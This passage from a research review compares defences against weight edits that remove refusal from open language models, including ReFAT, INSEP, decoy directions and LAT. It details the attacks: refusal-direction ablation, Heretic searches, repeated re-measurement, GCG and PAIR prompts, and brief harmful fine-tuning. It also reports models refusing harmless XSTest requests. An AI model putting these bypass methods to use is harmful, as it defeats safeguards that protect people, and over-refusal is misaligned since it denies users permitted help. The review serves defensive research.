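On the same Llama-3 8B model, however, ReFAT only reduced Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 85.3%. So a model can almost completely resist the kind of ablation it trained on and still be vulnerable to an edit that the attacker has searched for. This fits the failure of the two DeepRefusal variants with per-layer or recomputed directions, which Xie and colleagues had also attacked with a single direction.

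Another result in *Decoy Direction Optimization* may explain what the search achieves. Ablating the undefended Llama-3 8B lowered its MT-Bench score only from 7.89 to 7.47, but ablating the ReFAT version lowered it from 7.37 to 2.46. MT-Bench questions are harmless, so the attack had ruined the ReFAT model for ordinary use. The model may have learned to refuse whenever the refusal feature is missing, which would make it refuse harmless questions too when ablated. The low score could equally come from incoherent text. Heretic and the layer search both penalise edits that change replies to harmless prompts, so they would favour edits that remove refusal without triggering this shortcut. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

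On the same Llama-3 8B model, the GCG prompt attack succeeded 30.6% of the time with ReFAT and 27.7% without it, whereas Yu and colleagues had found in the original paper that ReFAT halved GCG's success rate. ReFAT did lower PAIR's success rate, from 55.1% to 30.0%. But it also reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 94.8% to 60.4%.

Both papers propose a competing defence, which is a reason for caution. Brugere and colleagues designed the composite and included prefilling, which INSEP trains against. They also trained their own version of ReFAT on BeaverTails and Alpaca instead of the original data. However, they gave ReFAT the same search budget as INSEP, and two separate groups found it weak against Heretic. The evidence is therefore fairly solid that ReFAT offers little protection against a searched weight edit. There is much weaker support for the finding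 that ReFAT is worse than no defence, since that depends on averaging over attacks and possibly on the training data.

### INSEP: making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

ReFAT and ART leave the refusal direction easy to measure and teach the model to cope without it. INSEP tries to make the measurement useless. Let p(x) = r̂·h(x) be the position of a prompt's activation along the refusal direction at one layer. For a set U of harmful prompts and a set S of harmless ones, INSEP defines their separability as

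d = (mean of p over U − mean of p over S)² / (variance of p over U + variance of p over S)

If harmful prompts average 4, harmless ones average 1 and each group has a variance of 0.5, then d = 9. If the averages move to 2.6 and 2.4 with the same variances, d falls to 0.04, and the difference in means is almost entirely noise. Shrinking all the activations doesn't lower d, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor.

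Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.
2. Pick the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart.
3. Recompute the refusal direction from those prompts, and find the layer where d is largest.
4. Update a LoRA adapter to reduce d there while keeping the model's behaviour the same.

Three further losses preserve the model's behaviour by training it on its own refusals of harmful requests, its own answers to harmless ones, and refusals that follow an agreeable opening. Without these losses, the model could reach low separability by ceasing to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

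On Llama-3.2 1B, INSEP training removed the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, as intended. A harmful prompt lay further along that direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% of the time afterwards, which is about chance. The information about harm is still easy to read from the trained model, since a linear classifier using another direction ranks the two correctly 99.9% of the time. But ablating that other direction doesn't stop the model refusing. It gave a harm score of only 0.036 on the INSEP model, compared with 0.395 on the undefended model.

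INSEP has the highest average composite on all eight models, with a mean of 0.799. Its worst-case composite has a mean of 0.741 and is the highest on every model except Mistral 7B, where circuit breakers narrowly beat it.

Separability accounts for less of INSEP's lead than the ranking suggests. Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B with only its three behavioural losses, dropping the separability loss and using random prompts instead of those easiest to tell apart. This version had a composite score of 0.692, compared with 0.878 for the full method in the same experiment and 0.470 for the undefended model. More than half of the gain therefore came from fairly ordinary fine-tuning with harmful openings. The stripped-down version also beat every published defence at its default settings, including ART at 0.607.

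That result is also relevant to ReFAT. INSEP trains the model on replies it wrote itself, while ReFAT in this comparison used answers from other datasets. Qi and colleagues had found that training a model on its own answers preserved its quality well. Testing ReFAT with INSEP's three behavioural losses would show how much of its poor result comes from ablation and how much from the training data.

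Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the defended model. Their attackers search over layers but, unlike Wollschläger and colleagues, don't use gradients to find whichever direction now controls refusal. A classifier can still find the harm signal, so such a search could use it. The attackers' prompts also came largely from the same sources as INSEP's training prompts. This overlap may matter little, since a check on Llama-3.2 1B with prompts from a different source gave a harm score of 0.033, compared with 0.489 without the defence.

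Other tests did find weaknesses in INSEP. It measures separability only at the last token of the prompt, and when the attacker could choose among the last five, worst-case harm on Llama-3.2 1B reached 0.328. Training on all five positions lowered it to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150. INSEP also refused 22% of harmless requests on Phi-4, about twice the undefended model's rate.

### Decoys that mislead the attacker

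Several other defences from 2026 also aim at the attacker's measurement. *Decoy Direction Optimization* changes one MLP neuron in each of several layers so that it reads the refusal feature a and writes a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction. The size of that vector is proportional to

βa² · σ(βa)

where β is a positive constant and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For large positive values, doubling a makes the decoy four times as large. If harmful prompts have a refusal feature of 4 and harmless ones 1, the decoy is roughly 16 times as large on the harmful ones. The difference in means then points mostly along the decoy, and the attacker removes that instead of refusal.

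This account omits that projecting out the difference between two means always makes the means equal at that layer, along the refusal direction as well as the decoy. Refusal can survive only because of signals elsewhere, such as those that later blocks add. Removing a direction that is mostly decoy removes little of these signals. The protection should therefore weaken when the attacker measures again after the first removal, and it does. On Llama-3 8B, a single round of ablation succeeded 1.8% of the time and Heretic 18.0%, but repeated measurement and removal succeeded as much as 65% of the time against a version with more varied decoys.

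ReFAT reached 60% under the same repeated attack, but only in the seventh round, when its MT-Bench score was 3.46. The decoy model still scored 6.17 when the attack peaked, so ReFAT leaves this attacker with a much less useful model.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) distorts the activations at one layer, where the attacker reads them, and repairs them at the next. The model's output stays nearly the same, but the attacker's estimate is wrong. On four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Heretic could not push the average refusal rate below 71.75% without changing ordinary behaviour too much, compared with 16.25% when the models were undefended. Brugere and colleagues tested neither this method nor the decoys, because both appeared after they had run their evaluation.

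*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal, and changes what the model outputs afterwards. It could work alongside a decoy, since the two act at different stages of the attack.

### Harmful fine-tuning defeats all seven

Brugere and colleagues also tried harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2 1B, using 100 training steps.

| Llama-3.2 1B | Harm after fine-tuning | Harm under the worst weight edit |
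|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |

After fine-tuning, every defence ended within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven ended above it, including Booster, which is designed to resist this attack. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main benchmark because it hardly separates the defences, but this may be the paper's most important result for a developer about to release weights. INSEP limits the worst weight edit to 0.146 on this model, but an attacker who collects harmful examples and trains briefly gets 0.717. The test covers only one small model, and larger models might resist for longer.

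## How safety training changes the representation of refusal

If a model keeps refusing after an attacker removes its refusal direction, its refusal must depend on something else. Training may have spread refusal over several directions, so removing one leaves most of the signal. It may have moved refusal to a new direction, layer or token, which an attacker can look for by repeating the measurement on the defended model. Training could also concentrate refusal further in one direction, which would make ablation easier.

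The published results differ by training method. LAT seems to concentrate the refusal signal slightly. R2D2 changes which layer has the best direction to remove, although this may not mean that refusal has moved. Varying the wording of refusals seems to spread the signal a little. This evidence comes from a few models with at most 9 billion parameters, none of them trained with ReFAT or DeepRefusal.

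### Counting directions

Most of these studies use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in a set of vectors. The researcher subtracts a harmless activation from each harmful one and writes the results as the rows of a matrix D. SVD splits this matrix into a sum:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each uᵢ gives the prompts' relative positions along vᵢ, and σᵢ gives the overall size of that component. The components are ordered from largest to smallest. Component i accounts for σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the total squared length of the rows.

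Stable rank turns these sizes into a single number:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank equals one divided by the first component's share. It is 1 if all the rows lie on one line and 2 if they divide evenly between two perpendicular directions.

Suppose four harmful prompts differ from the harmless average by (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first direction accounts for 36 of the total squared length of 40, so the stable rank is 40/36, or about 1.1. Projecting out the mean difference, (3, 0), removes 90% of the squared length. If two of the prompts instead differ by (3, 0) and two by (0, 3), the stable rank is 2, and projecting out the mean difference, (1.5, 1.5), removes only half of the squared length. A higher stable rank can therefore make ablation less effective.

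SVD ranks directions by how much of the difference between prompts they account for, and a large difference may have nothing to do with refusal. Only an intervention such as ablation can show whether the model uses a direction to refuse.

### LAT on Llama-2 7B

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. The first was the released chat model with its ordinary safety training. They trained the second further on perturbed embeddings, and the third with LAT at the fourth layer. They used an early form of LAT that searches for any perturbation that raises the model's loss, whereas the LAT model that Yu and colleagues tested was trained against perturbations meant to elicit specific harmful answers.

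Abbas and colleagues paired 100 AdvBench requests with 100 Alpaca instructions and recorded the differences in activations at the last token in layer 14. They then projected the mean difference out of the activations at every layer and token, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. They also tested each model with directions taken from other versions. The stable ranks below are calculated from the published shares.

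| Llama-2 7B | First component | Second component | Stable rank | Refusals, own direction removed | Refusals, ordinary model's direction removed | Refusals, LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 2.0 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 2.3 | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 1.9 | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

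The first two components account for about 74% of the squared length in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. Abbas and colleagues call this a more concentrated encoding. But most of the increase is in the second component, which rose from about 5% to 20%, while the first rose only from 49% to 54%, so one could equally say that the LAT model has two main directions and the ordinary model has one.

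Abbas and colleagues give both readings. In plots of the activations, LAT seemed to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap more, which they take as a sign of a more complex encoding that one direction can't easily capture. Later they conclude that a single vector approximates refusal better after LAT. The ablation results support the later conclusion, because the LAT model's direction was the most effective against all three models.

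The SVD shares are also a noisy measure of refusal. Each row compares two unrelated prompts, such as requests for a hacking script and for health tips, so part of the spread comes from the difference in topic. Abbas and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the average difference before the SVD. If they did, the first component would describe variation around the refusal direction rather than the direction itself.

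With each model's own refusal direction ablated, the LAT model refused 3.5 points less often than the ordinary one. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that LAT makes ablation more effective. The refusal rate after embedding-space training was higher, at 38.1%, and this difference is much too large to be explained by the choice of test requests.

The embedding-trained model's refusal rate still fell to 24.0% when the ordinary model's direction was removed and to 13.7% when the LAT model's was removed. Its refusal therefore still depended heavily on one direction, but its own difference in means was a poor estimate of that direction. The success of an attack that uses a model's own direction depends on both how concentrated refusal is and how accurately the difference in means estimates its direction. Defenders should also try directions from related models,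 which an attacker can compute just as easily.

Layer 14 gave the most effective direction in all three versions, so LAT does not seem to have moved refusal to other layers. When Abbas and colleagues used directions from layers 2 to 4, the LAT model gave unusually many invalid replies, and they could not fully explain why.

### Does R2D2 move refusal to other layers?

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Mistral 7B through 500 steps of R2D2, which trains on constantly updated GCG prompts. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat conversations alone. Both runs started from the base model rather than a chat model. The comparison therefore shows how R2D2 differs from general chat training, but not how it differs from refusal training on the same harmful requests.

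At five points in training, they computed the difference in means at many layers and at each of the last five prompt tokens. They rejected any direction whose removal changed the model's output too much on harmless prompts. From the rest, they chose the direction with the strongest effect on activations. Adding it had to move harmless prompts towards the harmful average, and removing it had to move harmful prompts towards the harmless average.

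The table shows the results for R2D2. "Fixed GCG" means the researchers generated the attack prompts once and reused them, while "new GCG" means they ran the attack again on that version of the model.

| Training step | Layer of best direction | Score of best direction | Fixed GCG success | New GCG success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 1.91 | 0.0% | – | 100% |
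| 50 | 23 | 1.94 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 24 | 1.84 | 0.0% | – | 100% |
| 250 | 0 | 1.13 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 0 | 1.07 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

The best refusal direction moved from a late layer to the first layer between steps 100 and 250. This shift is not a sign of robustness, because ordinary fine-tuning had also moved the direction to an early layer by step 50, and fixed GCG prompts still succeeded 50.5% of the time.

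This result may not show that refusal moved, because refusal might have stayed in the late layers and become harder to remove without disturbing ordinary replies. The score of the best direction fell by about 40%, but late-layer directions could still separate harmful from harmless prompts. Lan and colleagues point out that these directions had become less usable under their limit on changes to the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

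The early results are also hard to interpret because the model was refusing harmless prompts too. Up to step 100, it refused every XSTest prompt, and at steps 30 and 50 it also refused all 60 requests in a separate test of everyday usefulness. When a model refuses harmful and harmless prompts alike, the difference between its activations on the two can't represent its decision to refuse.

The ablation results are also evidence against treating the layer-0 direction as a refusal direction. At step 500, removing it at layer 0 cut the success of fixed GCG prompts from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised XSTest refusals from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing the three main directions at that layer cut GCG's success to zero and raised XSTest refusals to 96.8%. Removing the refusal direction had the opposite effect in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. The refusals here may have increased because editing the first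 layer garbles the prompt and R2D2 has taught the model to refuse anything that looks strange. The edit could also break the GCG suffixes, which depend on exact tokens.

Lan and colleagues conclude that R2D2 reorganises refusal without spreading it over more dimensions. They base this on effective rank, another way to count directions. If qᵢ is the share of component i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

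It stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27 in both runs, and one component accounted for at least 95% of the squared length throughout.

This measurement can't rule out that refusal spread, because each row of the matrix is an average over all the prompts at one layer and token position. Opposite signals for different kinds of harmful request would cancel in that average, so the SVD would miss them. Late layers also carry more weight. In Llama-3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues found that the mean difference had an average length of 0.72 in layers 1 to 5 and 5.44 in layers 11 to 15. Measured by squared length, a typical late layer would count about 57 times as much as an early one. If Mistral behaves similarly, the effective rank provides little information about its early layers.

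Lan and colleagues also measured how far the three main directions rotated during training. By step 500, the largest angle was 53° with ordinary fine-tuning and 43° with R2D2, even though the model with ordinary fine-tuning was much easier to attack. A large rotation is therefore not evidence of a strong defence. The angles may also be unreliable, because the second and third directions together account for less than 5% of the squared length.

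### Changes without any simulated attack

Refusal training without an attack can also change the geometry. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

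In every model, the three methods produced refusal directions that differed from the base model's and from one another. Those from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were the most alike. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the size of the activations, peaked between layers 22 and 30 after these two methods. After training on reasoning, it rose gradually through the network.

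A study of adversarial training therefore needs a control model trained on the same refusals without the attack. Otherwise, a change in the refusal direction or its layer could come from the fine-tuning alone. Abbas and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the original chat model. Lan and colleagues' control run included no attack prompts or refusal targets, so neither study fully isolates the effect of the attack.

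### Longer refusals that explain themselves

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to spread out the model's refusal signal by changing only the responses it learns to write. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals produce one concentrated signal that an attacker can easily remove. Their training responses begin with a neutral overview of the topic, such as what email spoofing is in an example about phishing, then refuse and explain why the request is unethical.

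GPT-4o wrote such refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, and the researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers. They fine-tuned three chat models on this data and then abliterated them. To choose which direction to remove, they tried directions from every layer and several token positions and kept the one that left the fewest refusals, as long as at least 70% of the replies stayed coherent. They used 550 harmful questions for the test.

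| Model | Original, refusals before and after abliteration | Extended refusals, before and after | Coherent replies after | MMLU with extended refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

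The remaining refusal rates are high, but the scoring may inflate them. The judge classified each reply as safe or unsafe, and Abu Shairah and colleagues counted safe replies as refusals. If an abliterated model gave only the harmless overview and never reached the refusal, its reply would probably still count as a refusal. Their second judge, Llama Guard 3, also sorts replies into safe and unsafe, so its similar results don't show whether the rates are inflated.

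The experiment also has no control model trained on short refusals to the same prompts, so some of the gain could come from the extra refusal training. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, however, ordinary refusal training did little against attacks that used a newly computed direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues report no test of over-refusal.

To explain the result, they measured the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations at the end of the network.

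| Model | Original, before and after abliteration | Extended refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 112.0 → 83.3 | 74.6 → 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100.9 → 67.0 | 79.6 → 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.3 → 47.5 | 75.0 → 65.0 |

Abliteration reduced the distance between the average representations of harmful and harmless prompts by 26% to 38% in the original models and by 10% to 18% in the models with extended refusals. This suggests that the removed direction accounted for less of the difference between the two kinds of prompt in the defended models. But the remaining distance can't explain why those models still refuse. After abliteration, the distance is 61.0 in the defended Llama-2 and 83.3 in the original, yet the defended model refuses more than four times as often.

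The distance between two averages also doesn't show how many directions represent refusal. Refusal may instead have moved to a later point in the reply. Ordinary models start refusing at the first word, so the last tokens of the prompt are a good place to measure the direction. A model with extended refusals first writes an overview, and it may not prepare the refusal until the overview is nearly finished. Brugere and colleagues likewise describe this method as dispersing refusal across token positions. Computing the direction at the token just before the refusal sentence and then removing it would test this explanation.

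### Varied refusal openings

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a more specific account of why refusal tends to collapse onto one direction. Suppose a model is learning to begin its reply with the token r. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

g = Wp − w_r

Here p contains the probabilities the model currently gives to each possible token, W contains one output vector per token, and w_r is the output vector for r. Training moves the activation roughly opposite to g, and so towards w_r. If nearly every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the activations for nearly every harmful prompt in the same direction. The direction varies if refusals start with different words.

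Labunets shows that the stable rank of the first-token targets is one divided by the frequency of the most common opening. With 16 equally common openings, it is 16. If half the refusals start with "I", it is 2, however varied the other half is. The stable rank of the activations on ordinary sets of harmful prompts was much lower than 16, between about 1 and 3 in OLMo-2 1B, the model used for all the experiments.

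For these measurements, Labunets subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the activation on each harmful prompt. This avoids the random pairing in Abbas and colleagues' study and keeps the differences between individual harmful prompts, which Lan and colleagues removed by averaging. Differences in topic among the harmful prompts still affect the result.

One experiment left the model unchanged and compared sets of 80 harmful prompts. The dataset's refusals for each set used between 1 and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation reduced refusals slightly less on those sets. But the sets also contained different requests, so differences in topic could have caused both effects.

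A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by using the same prompts throughout. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared the copies at the first point in training where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the difference in means.

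The largest drop in refusals during training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings (22 of 40 questions) and 37.5 with 16 (15 of 40). The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, and choosing the largest value from each run adds noise. In both runs, ablation worked best soon after the model had learned to refuse and then became less effective. The effect of ablation may therefore depend on how long the model trains as well as on how varied its refusals are.

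The released versions of OLMo-2 1B show that stable rank doesn't determine vulnerability to ablation. Its developers published the model after supervised fine-tuning and after several later training stages. The refusal directions were very similar across these versions, and the stable ranks largely overlapped, but ablation removed far fewer refusals from the earliest version.

The attack in these tests computed the refusal direction from the same prompts it then attacked, which helps the attacker, but it removed only one direction. With a stable rank as low as 3, removing two or three directions might undo much of the benefit. Labunets left such attacks for later work and considers varied refusals alone unlikely to be a complete defence.

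### The missing measurement in ReFAT and DeepRefusal

No one seems to have published a measurement of how refusal is spread across directions in a model trained with ReFAT or DeepRefusal. Yu and colleagues plotted the distribution of the refusal feature in the original Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2B. Brugere and colleagues measured how much INSEP makes harmful and harmless activations overlap, compared with undefended models.

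The attack results are only indirect evidence of how safety training changes the representation of refusal. Removing a newly computed direction weakened refusal in DeepRefusal's Llama-2 far more than removing the old one, so refusal had at least partly moved. DeepRefusal's Llama-3 resisted both attacks, as well as attacks using directions from concept cones. Its refusal signal may be spread out, or these ways of computing a direction may fail to find it, as happened with the embedding-trained Llama-2.

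The spread of refusal across several directions could also explain why the refusal direction was difficult to update during DeepRefusal's training, since removing any one direction might no longer have stopped refusal. Noisy estimates of the direction would cause the same difficulty.

A direct test would train several copies of one chat model on the same requests and refusals. One copy would get ordinary refusal training, another ReFAT and a third DeepRefusal. A fourth would train with random directions removed from its activations, to show whether any disturbance has the same effect. DeepRefusal also trains on harmful openings, so a fifth copy would get DeepRefusal without them.

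The researcher would then compute the stable rank for individual harmful prompts at every layer, at the end of the prompt and during the reply. They would remove directions one at a time, recomputing after each removal, and track harmful answers alongside ordinary usefulness. Removing one new direction should disable refusal if it had only moved, but if it had spread, harmful answers should increase gradually as more directions were removed. Swapping directions between the copies, as Abbas and colleagues did, would help distinguish real spreading from a poor estimate.

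Part of this work could begin now with the released DeepRefusal version of Llama-3 8B, but someone would first have to rebuild ReFAT.
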